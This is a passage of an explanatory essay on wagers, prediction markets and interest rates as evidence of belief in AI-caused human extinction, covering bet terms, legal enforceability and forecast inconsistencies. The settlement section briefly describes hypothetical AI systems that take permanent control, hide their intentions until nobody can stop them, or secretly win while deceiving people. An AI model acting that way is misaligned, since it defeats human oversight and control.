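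Some readers thought this was a misuse of betting. One wrote that it was slightly bad to present a bet that loses money on average as a judgement about the facts, when the bettor hoped to make up the loss in publicity for a cause. This commenter had worried about the same problem in prediction markets, particularly those with little trading, where a campaigner could cheaply move the price and the result would still look like a forecast. The commenter's more extreme example was the investor Balaji Srinivasan's 2023 bet that bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days, which he soon had to concede. Another reader agreed that signalling makes bets a worse guide to what people believe.

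Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money. He thought there was a 50% chance he would never have to repay, and that otherwise his investments would more than cover the debt. His defenders added that the amount of discussion showed the bet was working as publicity, even if he could have got better odds.

The critics are right that the odds a bettor accepts don't reliably show how likely she thinks extinction is. Suppose two campaigners each accept €10,000 now and promise to pay back €20,000 if humanity survives to a deadline, and each values the publicity at €10,000. One thinks extinction by then is 2% likely and the other thinks it is 60% likely. The first still roughly breaks even, because the publicity makes up for the extra €10,000 she will probably have to pay. An observer therefore can't tell from the bets which campaigner is more worried, and will overestimate the first one's worry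 if he doesn't know about the publicity.

But a bet like this can still be evidence of sincerity in a looser sense, because people don't usually risk thousands of euros to publicise a danger they think is imaginary. A donation of the same size would be equally good evidence, and nobody would try to infer a probability from it.

It also matters whether the bettor admits the motive. Colbourn admitted his in the discussion, and the commenter who complained about publicity bets praised this one for being unusually public. A careful reader can therefore give the bet less weight, but someone who hears only that a man bet €20,000 on the end of the world will probably take it for a forecast.

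Colbourn also wanted the stakes to be large for publicity. He thought a small bet would have little impact, since Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made one. Large stakes partly answer the complaint that extinction bets are too small to mean anything, because a bettor with more to lose shows more commitment. But if he is also betting to get attention, the odds are weaker evidence of what he believes.

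### Why so few people have bet

Before the bet with Grilo, Colbourn had spent nearly a year offering similar terms on X. He would take up to $250,000 and return double after five years. He told Grilo in 2024 that one person had accepted, for about $30.

This offer should have been very attractive to a sceptic, because it paid about 15% a year after inflation, three times the long-run return on shares that Grilo used for comparison. Someone who was sure that humanity would survive, and who could otherwise earn 5%, should have refused only if they thought Colbourn was less than 64% likely to pay. Caplan thinks it suspicious that pessimists don't borrow heavily, but by the same logic it is also suspicious that optimists didn't rush to lend.

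Most optimists had probably never heard of the offer, and Grilo learned of it only about two months before he announced his own bet. Those who had heard of it would have had to trust a stranger on the internet for five years. The lack of takers is therefore not evidence that people secretly feared extinction.

More optimists offered to bet after Grilo's announcement. One commenter offered $10,000 on the same terms, others suggested amounts from $100 upwards, and one was willing to bet six figures. Another reader later said he would happily copy bruce's arrangement at half the size. He saw it more as a trade between donors than a wager, and liked the idea of beating the market for a charity while reducing the risk of doom by a minute amount.

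Colbourn had meant the bet for "enemies, not friends", but most of these offers came from people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to spend money and time. He pointed out that many of its members already take the danger from AI seriously. He particularly wanted to bet against an effective accelerationist, someone who thinks AI development should go as fast as possible. According to bruce, he also preferred donors who wouldn't otherwise have given to PauseAI or similar causes, stakes of $10,000 to $250,000, and a deadline around 2030. Few people met all of these conditions and were willing to trust him.

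People who are willing to bet can still have trouble finding someone to bet against. One commenter said that on almost every question, people with views on either side of his would rather bet with each other. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% might gain a little by betting against Grilo or Colbourn, but those two gain more by betting against each other. Such bets therefore tend to attract people with the most extreme views, and the views in between go unrecorded.

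Pessimists willing to bet are even scarcer. When Caplan announced his second bet, he wrote that Yudkowsky had legions of disciples but that nobody else had tried to make the same bet with Caplan until then. This was a little unfair to Colbourn, who had told Grilo two years earlier that he had tried to interest Caplan without success, though Caplan may never have seen the message. Apart from Colbourn, nobody seems to have come forward in nine years to accept Caplan's money, even though many people say they expect AI to kill everyone.

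Some of the people who didn't take the bets may be exaggerating. Others may think that extinction is likely but will come after 2030, or may be able to borrow more cheaply from a bank. The two men who took the bets had reasons of their own, so their choices don't show how common each of these explanations is.

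## How such a bet is settled and enforced

Three of these bets have published terms detailed enough to show who would win after a catastrophe short of extinction. They are Caplan's 2017 bet with Yudkowsky, Grilo's 2024 bet with Colbourn, and bruce's 2025 arrangement with Colbourn. Each pair chose a different test of whether the world had ended, so one optimist could win and another get nothing after the same catastrophe.

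### What counts as the end of the world

Colbourn and bruce chose the simplest test, under which Colbourn owes each instalment only if more than one billion biological humans are alive when it falls due. In his bet with Grilo, Colbourn owes the money if Grilo or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027.

Yudkowsky wrote the terms of his bet with Caplan, and they are much longer. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth. If there are none, the outcome depends on whether an AI outside human control is diverting most of humanity's "cosmic resource endowment" (everything in space that people could otherwise have used) to things of little value. Yudkowsky added that this endowment was "what I actually care about", but the two men agreed to bet on human survival, the outcome that mattered to Caplan, so the loss of the endowment can't win Yudkowsky the bet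 while anyone remains on the surface.

The word "biological" excludes uploads, people whose minds run on computers. If everyone became an upload before the deadlines and lived happily, Colbourn would owe bruce nothing, and Caplan would probably still win because no AI would have wasted the endowment. Grilo's terms don't settle whether an uploaded Colbourn counts as alive.

Yudkowsky also can't avoid paying in 2030 by arguing that everyone lives in a simulation, or that an AI has secretly won and is deceiving people. Caplan wins if people still seem to be alive on Earth and nobody definitely knows that anything like this has happened. Without this clause, a pessimist could always claim that the disaster was hidden. But some pessimists fear an AI that hides its intentions until nobody can stop it, and Caplan could collect his $200 while such an AI was still hiding them.

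### Four futures under three contracts

The table shows how each bet would come out in four possible futures. For bruce, it considers only the payment due in January 2028.

| What happens | Caplan's bet | Grilo's bet | bruce's arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes permanent control, but nearly everyone lives | Caplan wins | Grilo almost certainly wins | bruce wins |
| AI causes a collapse that leaves 500 million people | Caplan wins | Grilo wins only if Colbourn or an heir survives | Colbourn owes nothing |
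| A pandemic kills a billion people, and experts dispute whether AI caused it | Caplan wins | Grilo wins if Colbourn or an heir survives | bruce wins |
| Extinction begins a month before the deadline and takes three months | Caplan wins | Grilo wins if Colbourn or an heir is alive at the deadline | It depends how many people have died by January |

All three optimists would be entitled to their money if AI took permanent control and let people live, although many pessimists would call that an existential catastrophe. The three disagree most about the collapse. A reader of Caplan's post pointed out that a nuclear war started by an AI wouldn't count as the end of the world under the terms of his bet. With 500 million survivors, about one person in sixteen would be left. If Colbourn and four heirs each had that chance independently, the chance that at least one of them was alive to owe Grilo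 the money would be 28%. Families often live or die together, so the real figure might be lower.

The choice of test greatly affects what a refusal can show. Suppose a woman gives a 30% chance of existential catastrophe before the deadline, made up of 15% for AI control with nearly everyone alive, 10% for a collapse to 500 million people, and 5% for extinction. By her estimates, she has a 5% chance of keeping the money on Caplan's terms and a 15% chance on bruce's. She could turn down Caplan's bet at almost any multiple he would want and still sincerely believe that the risk of catastrophe is 30%.

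Slow extinction creates a similar problem. Someone who expects AI to seize power in 2029 and the last people to die in 2035 should refuse a bet that ends in 2030, because she expects people to still be alive then and would lose. Losing $200 might not matter to her after a takeover, but that is a poor reason to accept the bet.

### Why the cause rarely matters

Caplan's is the only one of the three contracts that depends on what ended the world. Under its terms, he wins if a person who controls an AI deliberately uses it to kill everyone, but this clause could never earn him anything. Nobody would be left to pay if the culprit died too, and if the culprit survived on Earth, Caplan would win anyway because a biological human would remain on its surface. He also couldn't collect if an asteroid or a natural plague killed everyone, as he recognised when he made the bet.

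The three pairs would therefore have no reason to argue over the disputed pandemic in the table, because they only have to count survivors. The cause could decide Caplan's bet only if no biological humans were left on the Earth's surface but someone, such as an upload or a colonist in space, could still pay.

Cause matters much more in bets on disasters that most people survive. In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker that an event of "bioterror or bioerror" starting by the end of 2020 would cause a million casualties within six months. They made the bet on Long Bets, a website for long-term wagers, and the loser's $400 would go to charity. Covid killed more than a million people, but Rees could win only if human action had caused the outbreak, for example through a laboratory accident.

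UnHerd reported that Martin Rees and Steven Pinker still hadn't settled the bet when the deadline passed. Rees (2021) returned to the question in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* in June 2021 but gave no verdict. The science writer Matt Ridley expected Rees to pay, but thought this would probably be the wrong result.

A bet on a million deaths caused by AI could be even harder to settle. If a terrorist designed a virus with help from a chatbot, one side could blame the chatbot and the other the terrorist. The contract could require proof that AI was responsible, but then its price would measure the chance that AI causes such a disaster and investigators can prove it. If traders thought the disaster had a 4% chance of happening and that investigators could prove AI's role half the time, the contract should trade at about 2 cents, even if its buyers valued money normally.

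### Inflation, heirs and arbiters

Even an optimist who has clearly won needs to know how much they are owed. All three repayments rise with inflation, but only Grilo and Colbourn specified exactly how. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn's €20,000 debt rises with American consumer prices between April 2024 and December 2027, even though it is in euros. If American prices rose by 12% and European prices by 8%, Colbourn would owe €22,400, although €21,600 would buy as much in Europe as €20,000 did in April 2024.

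When a reader asked bruce what "inflation adjusted" meant, bruce gave the loose illustration that $1,000 in 2000 was worth about $1,200 in 2025. The figure is more than $1,800 according to the US consumer price index. Two people settling a debt from memory could honestly disagree by that much.

In 2017, Yudkowsky planned for the possibility that the consumer price index would fail. If the government abolishes or distorts it, he and Caplan will agree on another index or ask a third party. A government shutdown later stopped officials from collecting prices for October 2025, and the United States never published a full index for that month.

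Bettors can also die for ordinary reasons. Caplan's heirs could collect his winnings, and Yudkowsky's main heir would take over the debt if they inherited more than $200 from him. That limit doesn't rise with inflation, although the debt does. American prices have risen by more than a third since January 2017, so an heir who received $210 would already owe more than they inherited. If Grilo dies, Colbourn must pay the last organisation that Grilo named. Grilo gets nothing if Colbourn and all his heirs die first, even if everyone else survives.

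People may also forget their bets. In Econlib's *I win a bet that I had forgotten* (2024), the winner describes thanking the loser for coming forward and telling him how many people renege. The winner then noticed a clause at the end of the bet under which the loser owed him nothing.

Caplan and Yudkowsky would take an ambiguous outcome to a third party acceptable to both, but they haven't named one, so they might have to argue about the arbiter first. Grilo's published terms don't mention an arbiter. Under *The Rules of Long Bets*, the Long Now Foundation decides the winner if the bettors disagree or one of them has died. It also collects both stakes at the start. WIRED's *Wanna Bet* (2002) reported that the foundation treats these stakes as tax-deductible donations. Gwern writes in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* that the site is legal in the United States because the winnings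 go to charity.

This solves the problems of memory, default and arbitration, but it makes an extinction bet pointless for the pessimist, who gets nothing beforehand. People have still tried. Gwern lists a Long Bet on whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth between 2008 and 2018. If the person who bet that it would had been right, no charity could have received the money.

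jefftk (2019), in *Long Term Bets*, describes two other methods. For larger sums he has used a joint account, which also locks up the money. Mostly he trusts the other person and confirms the terms by email. Of these methods, only trust leaves a pessimist free to spend what she receives, so a prepaid bet depends either on her honesty or on a court.

### Whether a court would make the loser pay

English judges once heard a case about a bet of almost the same form. Selin's *Betting on Napoleon's Life* recounts how Sir Mark Sykes told his dinner guests in 1802 that Napoleon's life was in great danger. He offered a guinea a day for as long as Napoleon lived to anyone who would give him 100 guineas. A clergyman, Robert Gilbert, accepted at once. Sykes paid him £970 before stopping, and in 1812 Gilbert sued for another £2,296.

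Gilbert had to prove that Napoleon was still alive, so he called a messenger who had recently seen the emperor reviewing his troops. Sykes's lawyer asked the messenger how he could be sure the man he saw was Napoleon. The jury then decided that the bet hadn't been serious. When Gilbert asked for a new trial, the judges refused because they thought the bet was against public policy. It gave Sykes a reason to want Napoleon assassinated, and Gilbert a reason to protect an enemy who was threatening to invade.

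A court would have less reason to fear a bet on human survival, since neither side could profit from causing extinction. But the jury's verdict could worry today's optimists. English courts enforce an agreement only if the parties meant it to be legally binding. A court might doubt that they did, because Caplan's terms include a joke about exploiting his winning streak, and Grilo and Colbourn completed their agreement with what Grilo called "informal signatures".

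Gambling law is no longer the main obstacle in England. Smith's *The Enforceability of Wagers in New Brunswick* describes how English courts originally enforced most bets but became increasingly hostile to them, until Parliament made them all void in 1845. The Gambling Act 2005 reversed this. Under the part of the Act titled *Legality and Enforceability of Gambling Contracts*, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract just because it relates to gambling, though other rules against unlawful contracts still apply.

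HMRC's *Inheritance Tax Manual*, a guide for British tax officials, confirms that a gambling debt is enforceable if the gambling was lawful. A private bet between two people who don't take bets as a business is probably lawful. If the loser of a lawful bet dies, the estate should have to pay the debt before the heirs receive anything.

New York law gives optimists much less protection. New York State Senate's *Illegal wagers, bets and stakes* (2014) makes a bet unlawful if it depends on any "unknown or contingent event whatever", which clearly includes human survival until 2030. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Obligations Law Section 5-411* voids contracts for money staked on such a bet, so a court shouldn't order the pessimist to pay.

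A New York judge could refuse to enforce an agreement like Colbourn and Grilo's even if the optimist presented it as a loan rather than a bet. New York caps interest on most private loans to individuals at 16% a year, and Colbourn agreed to pay Grilo about 21% on top of inflation.

Securing a bet with property doesn't necessarily help. One person who wanted to bet against Colbourn asked for security such as a building. Colbourn replied that someone who had consulted a lawyer had told him such a contract wouldn't be enforceable. He didn't give the lawyer's reason. Since 2007, English gambling law alone wouldn't make such a contract unenforceable, though a mortgage also has to meet formal requirements. In some American states, gambling law would be enough. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Gaming Contracts and Futures* has almost the same wording as New York's statute but also voids any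 transfer of property made to secure a bet.

### The conditional gift deed

bruce thought that doubts about enforcement were holding back arrangements of this kind, and published a template for a conditional gift deed to make them easier. On paper, bruce and Colbourn didn't bet. bruce's donation to PauseAI US and Colbourn's promise of later payments were separate gifts.

A deed is a formal document that a person making a promise usually signs in front of a witness. In England it can bind them even if they receive nothing in return, whereas an ordinary promise of a gift can't. Hirsch (2014) notes in *Formalizing Gratuitous and Contractual Transfers* that the law has traditionally applied separate formal rules to gifts and contracts, so the choice of document can matter.

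A court might still decide that the two gifts were a bet. Smith quotes a judge's 1892 definition, under which the parties to a wager have no interest in the contract beyond what they will win or lose. bruce could argue that both sides also wanted to support a charity. But Colbourn presumably wouldn't have promised the payments without the donation, and whether he owes them depends on an uncertain future event.

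The deed may not make Colbourn's promise enforceable in New York. The state no longer gives special force to a promise made under seal, the traditional equivalent of a deed, so a promise there generally needs something in return to be binding. If bruce's donation counts as that return, the arrangement looks like a bet; otherwise, the promise looks like an ordinary offer of a gift, which Colbourn could withdraw. The deed is therefore most likely to work in England, where people need it less because gambling contracts are already enforceable.

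bruce didn't claim to have solved these problems. The post warns that its author isn't a lawyer, that the template isn't legal advice or the exact wording of the agreement with Colbourn, and that it doesn't guarantee enforcement. bruce chose the deed because it was the easiest option to get hold of, not because it was the strongest.

These legal differences can affect the odds even if nobody's fear of AI changes. Suppose an optimist thinks a pessimist has a 5% chance of defaulting if he can sue her in England, and a 30% chance if he has to rely on her honour in New York. If he would accept $2 for each $1 he stakes in England, he should ask for about $2.71 in New York.

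## What open markets and interest rates say about extinction

In an open market, people can bet on extinction without finding an opponent or drafting a contract. Hundreds of people on Manifold trade on whether AI will wipe out humanity, and the forecasting site Metaculus collects estimates on much the same question. Some economists look to the far larger market for long-term loans. They argue that anyone who lends money for thirty years is betting that people will be around to use the repayment, so long-term interest rates should be high if investors fear extinction.

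### What the forecasting sites show

Traders on Manifold use a currency called mana. According to AI Impacts, they can buy it with real money and donate it to charity, but they can't withdraw it. Metaculus is a forecasting site, not a market. Its users enter a probability, and the site scores them once the question resolves. It also combines their forecasts into a single figure, giving some users more weight than others.

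The Manifold market on extinction before 2030 defines extinction strictly. It resolves to NO if even one human is known to be alive anywhere in the observable universe on 1 January 2030. Following Metaculus, it counts as human any biological creature that descends from the people of about 2000 through a chain of live births, or that could have viable offspring with them. Uploads don't count.

The table gives the forecasts on five related questions. The price for 2100 comes from Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, and the other Manifold price from Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*. The Metaculus questions are by three of its users, jzima (2017), lbiii (2024) and will_aldred (2024), in *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*

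| Question | Site | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI wipe out humanity before 2100? | Manifold | 14% (814 traders) | June 2026 |
| Will AI kill more than 5% of people within three months, before 2030? | Manifold | 5% (7 traders) | March 2025 |
| Will humans go extinct by 2100, from any cause? | Metaculus | 1% | November 2025 |
| Will AI reduce humanity to under 5,000 people before 2100? | Metaculus | 2% (76 forecasters) | October 2025 |
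| Will humans be extinct five years after AGI? | Metaculus | 2% (142 forecasters) | October 2025 |

The Manifold price for AI wiping out humanity before 2100 is seven times the Metaculus forecast for AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. Yet the Metaculus event is slightly broader, since it would also include a disaster with 4,000 survivors.

### Why points favour betting on survival

A trader who only wants mana, Manifold's play money, should never hold a bet on extinction to the end, because she can't collect if she is right. She should bet on survival or not trade at all. Metaculus forecasters have a similar incentive, because they are scored only if people survive, and then the lowest forecast of extinction scores best.

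YES holders could still profit in a few cases. A trader called jack pointed out that if everyone became an upload, YES holders could collect their mana, provided that Manifold still existed. A trader could also buy YES and sell it after a scare raised the price.

Plenty of people bet on extinction anyway. Losing mana does them little harm, and buying YES lets them state an opinion or push up a price they think is too low. Some may want to alarm visitors to the site. A reader commenting on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, a list of such markets, wrote that many of them "effectively serve as mana-weighted polls". In such a poll, someone who stakes 10,000 mana can count for a hundred times as much as someone who stakes 100. The reader's example was a market on how AI would kill everyone, where a slow takeover of resources was ahead of an engineered pandemic. Nobody can expect to collect on either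 answer, so the prices show which stories appeal to people with mana.

The market on AI killing more than 5% of people has survivors in most of the cases where it could pay. But a commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, noted that most disasters of that size would kill everyone, so traders are really pricing the much narrower case in which half a billion people die and Manifold can still settle. Suppose a trader gives a 30% chance to AI killing everyone before 2030 and a 2% chance to the narrower case. She has no reason to pay more than about 3 mana for a contract that pays 100, although she thinks the event in the title is 32% likely. (The price is 3 rather than 2 because she can disregard the futures in which she is dead.)

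Some markets avoid the problem by paying only if people survive. In Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100*, traders bet on how much danger from AI it was right to expect in 2023. The market stood at 38% in September 2025, with 17 traders. Its creator promises to poll experts in 2100, including any superintelligences, on how likely it was that AI would cause extinction or something worse before 2075. Traders therefore have to predict the opinions of experts who know that the disaster didn't happen and might underestimate a danger they escaped by luck.

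Manifold's market *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* is cancelled if everyone is dead. Its traders gave 42% to an "AI winter", in which progress stalls, and 30% to a benign superintelligence. The creator later said that a superintelligence would count as benign even if it had killed many people, as long as humanity survived. These prices are conditional on survival, so they would be the same whether survival was 10% or 99% likely.

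### How distant deadlines distort prices

A bet on survival until 2100 will probably win, but it ties up the trader's mana for more than seventy years. Scrooge McDuck, a LessWrong user, says this is one reason such markets are unappealing even to traders who bet NO, since they can earn more per year elsewhere.

At a price of 14%, a NO share costs 86 mana and pays 100 in January 2100, a return of about 0.2% a year. A trader who is certain that humanity will survive but can make 5% a year on other markets should pay less than 3 mana for the share, so she would bet against extinction only if the price implied a risk above 97%. A few traders could therefore push the price to 14%, or to 50%, and people who thought this absurd would have no good financial reason to push it back.

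The distortion is smaller for a nearer deadline. In October 2026 the same trader would pay about 85 mana for a NO share that pays 100 in January 2030, so she would not bet against extinction if its price were below about 15%. That margin of error is still large for a risk that many forecasters put at 1% or less.

Having to tie up mana therefore lets a price stay too high, while nobody being able to collect on extinction tends to make it too low. An outsider can't tell which effect is larger. Metaculus forecasters can enter 1% without tying anything up, which may partly explain why their estimates are lower than Manifold's.

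A site can reduce the problem by paying interest on the money in a trader's positions. If it paid 5% a year, the trader in the example would have no reason to prefer shorter markets. It could also lend traders part of their stakes back, but this would help pessimists who buy YES as well. If a site lends back 90 of every 100 mana until the market resolves, a pessimist can use the 90 in the meantime and will never repay it if everyone dies, much like the pessimist in a prepaid bet. Prices could then change because the site changed its lending terms, even if nobody changed their mind about AI.

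### Forecasts that contradict each other

Extinction from AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause. But jack noticed that Manifold's market on extinction from any cause was trading below a similar market on AI alone. He blamed the conjunction fallacy, in which people think a specific event is more likely than a broader one that includes it.

Suppose extinction from any cause trades at 8 and extinction from AI at 12. On an ordinary exchange, traders would quickly remove this gap. A trader can buy YES on the first for 8 and NO on the second for 88, and at least one of them must pay 100. But her profit is only 4 mana on 96, and she might wait years for it. She can make more by buying only the NO on AI, or by trading on something else.

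The Metaculus forecasts have been inconsistent too. To defend a 14% estimate for extinction this decade, jack multiplied five of them together:

- a 50% chance of weak AGI by the beginning of 2027
- a 48% chance of superintelligence within three years after that
- a 50% chance that the transition goes badly
- a 75% chance that an AI catastrophe which kills a tenth of humanity kills at least 95%
- a 40% chance that humanity dies out after a fall that large

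The result is 3.6% by about 2030, while the direct Metaculus question gave only 1.4% by 2100. He thought the true figure was much higher than 3.6% because the events are correlated.

*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found a similar conflict. Metaculus users gave a 0.3% chance of extinction by 2100, but their answers to other questions implied a 12.16% chance that the population would fall by more than 95%. Both could be right only if humanity would almost certainly recover from such a collapse, yet by November 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave a 22% chance of extinction within twenty years of the population falling below 400 million. Multiplying 12.16% by 22% gives about 2.7%, nine times the direct forecast.

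The forecasts seem to conflict partly because different people answer each question, as a commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* pointed out. Perhaps no single forecaster holds all of these views. The people attracted to a specialised question about AI catastrophe may also be more worried than those who answer a general question about extinction.

A single figure can also hide deep disagreement. In January 2025, the Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* had 44 forecasters, with a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%. Eight answers of 99% and 36 of 1% would produce the same median and nearly the same mean. Someone who saw only the median might conclude that the forecasters agreed the risk was tiny.

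Forecasts for different deadlines also depend on when people expect the danger. In January 2025, Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) had a median date of 2046 for the last death, with a 25% chance of it coming before late 2032 and a 75% chance before early 2101. If Manifold's traders expected the same timing, their 14% for 2100 would include nearly 5% before the end of 2032. A much lower price for 2030 could still be consistent with this, so prices for two deadlines plainly contradict each other only if the price for the earlier one is higher.

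### Why fear of extinction should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors' expectations about AI should affect real interest rates. A person who expects to be dead in thirty years has little reason to save for then. If many people think like this, they will lend less, and borrowers will have to offer higher rates. Rates should also rise if people expect AI to make them rich, because they will have less need to save. The paper's benchmark for such an AI boom is growth in world output of more than 30% a year.

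The standard formula is:

*r* ≈ *ρ* + *h* + *γg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how much people prefer money now out of impatience, *h* is the yearly chance of extinction, and *g* is the yearly growth of spending per person. *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If *γ* is 1, people who are 1% richer value an extra dollar about 1% less.

Each term makes a dollar next year less attractive than a dollar today, and the interest rate has to make up for it. Suppose *ρ* is 1%, *γ* is 1 and *g* is 1.5%. The real interest rate should then be about 2.5% with no risk of extinction, and about 5.5% with a risk of 3% a year.

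In an interview on 31 March 2026, Halperin said the thirty-year real interest rate was 2.75% that morning (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). That was the highest in 20 or 25 years but half of what the example predicts. A risk of 3% a year adds up to a 60% chance of extinction over thirty years, and investors as a group don't seem to be lending as if they believed the risk was that high.

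But the rate is a poor guide to smaller risks. The same assumptions leave 0.25 percentage points of it unexplained. If fear of extinction accounted for all of this, investors would be putting the risk at about 7% over thirty years. That figure rises to 31% if people have no impatience (*ρ* is zero) and falls to zero if *ρ* is 1.25%. Economists don't know *ρ* nearly precisely enough to choose between these answers.

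A moderate risk would also be hard to notice in interest rates. A 10% chance of extinction over thirty years would add only about 0.35 percentage points to the thirty-year rate, while Halperin says long-term rates have risen by three or four points since the worst of the Covid pandemic, probably because of monetary policy. He claims only that investors aren't confidently expecting growth of 30%, or even 10%, in the near future, and he thinks an expected rise to 5% would be hard to detect.

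The evidence supports the formula better for growth than for extinction. Chow and his co-authors compared inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with later economic growth, and found that higher real rates tended to come before faster growth. They found a similar link using inflation forecasts from 89 countries. For the risk of death, they rely on theory and on other researchers' studies of how people save when they expect to die sooner. Nobody has observed a bond market in which most investors expected extinction.

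A new version of the paper came out in June 2026. According to Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, it keeps the main argument but recognises several ways in which AI might fail to raise interest rates. For example, uncertainty about the future can make people save more as a precaution. The appendix also discusses models in which growth brings new kinds of goods. Someone who expects to be rich in 2050 may still want to save if they think a treatment for ageing will be on sale by then. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a related objection, that growth "is not really one thing".

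### Other reasons for rates to move

A high interest rate wouldn't show whether investors expected extinction or rapid growth. If *γ* is 1, a 3% yearly risk of extinction raises the rate as much as three extra percentage points of annual growth would. Share prices may not distinguish the two either. Extinction would make shares worthless, but Chow and his co-authors point out that a boom could also lower share prices, because high interest rates reduce the present value of future profits.

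Corporate borrowing can also raise rates. Halperin mentions Meta's bond of about $27 billion and thinks that borrowing by AI companies is probably already pushing rates up. A Reuters columnist links higher borrowing costs in 2026 to an oil shock and to spending on AI, which Goldman Sachs expects to reach $7.6 trillion over five years. Government policy also affects rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Stephen Miran, a Federal Reserve governor, thought recent fiscal policy, including higher tariffs, was pulling the natural interest rate down.

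Economists disagree about whether AI should raise or lower interest rates. Blockworks contrasts two papers by Caleb Maresca. In the first, people rush to buy AI-related assets before human work loses its value, which pushes rates up even without any risk of extinction. In the second, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year but the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the gains in this model may go to people who own risky assets, while others, whose wages AI threatens, buy safe bonds. If the second model is right, a low rate wouldn't be evidence that investors doubt AI's importance.

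### Bond yields after new AI models

If investors care about the long-term effects of AI, news about AI should move bond yields. Andrews and Farboodi tested this by looking at how yields changed when companies released major models. The first version of their study covered 15 release dates and five companies, according to MIT Sloan. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025, and four companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

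The researchers followed yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it. They started early because some outsiders try new models before the public does. To see whether the movements could be chance, they picked random dates within the same years 5,000 times.

On average, yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds. After a correction for testing many kinds of bond, the fall was statistically significant within 15 trading days of a release, but not over the full 30. Forecasters on Metaculus brought forward their median date for general AI around 17 of the releases and pushed it back around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases that seemed to show faster progress.

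This is the opposite of what the argument about extinction or explosive growth predicts. In the researchers' simplest model, a typical release either made investors expect 0.049 percentage points less growth a year or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. The second figure is double the first because the model sets *γ* at 2. An extreme outcome means either extinction or a future so rich that nobody needs more money. The model groups the two because a bond would be worthless in both.

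Reassurance about extinction is unlikely to explain the whole fall. If it did, investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have dropped by 2.93 percentage points over 30 releases. They would have had to start at about 3% a year or more in late 2022, when long-term real rates were lower than in 2026. The researchers call their estimates surprisingly large and regard some of the model's assumptions as implausible.

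They also compare an ordinary government bond with an inflation-linked one that pays on the same date, which is a more direct test. Extinction would make both worthless. Suppose the ordinary bond costs $40 and the linked one $50. If investors become more confident of survival and nothing else changes, both prices might rise by 5%, to $42 and $52.50, but the ordinary bond would still cost 80% as much as the linked one. In the data, this ratio changed around AI releases for bonds lasting nine years or more, although the evidence at each maturity was fairly weak. So something besides the chance of extinction must have changed, perhaps expected inflation.

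In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) question the idea that falling yields are bad news about growth. They think good news about AI may make American government debt safer, because faster growth would improve the government's finances. Andrews and Farboodi reply that the cost of insuring against an American default should then have fallen too, but they found no strong pattern in that cost.

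Most of the AI models in the original study were proprietary. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) added open-weight models, which anyone can use and modify, and found that yields moved in the opposite direction after their release. He suggests that the total effect of AI releases on yields may be smaller than the first study implied. The two studies are reasonable evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but they don't estimate how likely investors think extinction is.

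### Whether a worried investor could move the rate

In a January 2023 post, which Halperin (2023) summarises, Chow and his co-authors wrote that 30- to 50-year real rates were low, so either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were badly wrong. If investors were underestimating AI, people could profit by betting that rates would rise, and philanthropists could borrow cheaply to do good immediately.

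A bond that pays $100 in thirty years, adjusted for inflation, costs $44 at a real interest rate of 2.75%. A pessimist about AI can borrow the bond, sell it, and plan to buy it back later. If other investors suddenly came to believe that extinction was 3% likely every year, the rate would rise to about 5.75%, the bond would fall to $19, and she would make roughly $25. But if nobody agreed with her for ten years and the rate didn't change, the bond would rise to $58 as repayment came closer, and she would have lost about $14 even if AI then killed everyone, as she had predicted.

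Like a holder of the put options Cowen recommends, she profits only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the money. Strange Loop Canon adds that she could run out of money before they agree with her.

Such a trade can also make money for reasons unrelated to AI. The thirty-year real rate was higher in March 2026 than in January 2023, so someone who bet on a rise would probably have profited. But Halperin attributes most of the rise in rates since the pandemic to monetary policy, so the profit would be poor evidence that investors had started to fear extinction.

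Wealthy investors also have the most influence on rates. Suppose investors with 2% of all wealth think extinction is 10% likely each year, and everyone else thinks it is impossible. If the rate reflects the average belief, weighted by wealth, their belief raises it by only 0.2 percentage points. Many of the largest buyers may have no view on extinction. Pension funds and insurers buy long-term bonds to cover payments they have promised, and a fund manager who feared extinction would still have to make those payments if she was wrong. A low rate could therefore mean that investors have considered the risk and dismissed it, or that most of them have never thought about it.

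### Hanson's reading of asset prices

Hanson tried to learn about catastrophes from a wider set of prices. In Overcoming Bias' *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*, he used a model by the economists Robert Pindyck and Neng Wang, who had worked out what American share returns, interest rates and investment between 1947 and 2008 implied about sudden losses of capital, such as buildings and machines. They estimated that such a shock comes about every 1.4 years and destroys around 4% of capital on average. The chance of at least one shock that destroys more than a share *L* within *T* years is:

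1 − exp(−0.734 × *T* × (1 − *L*)^*α*)

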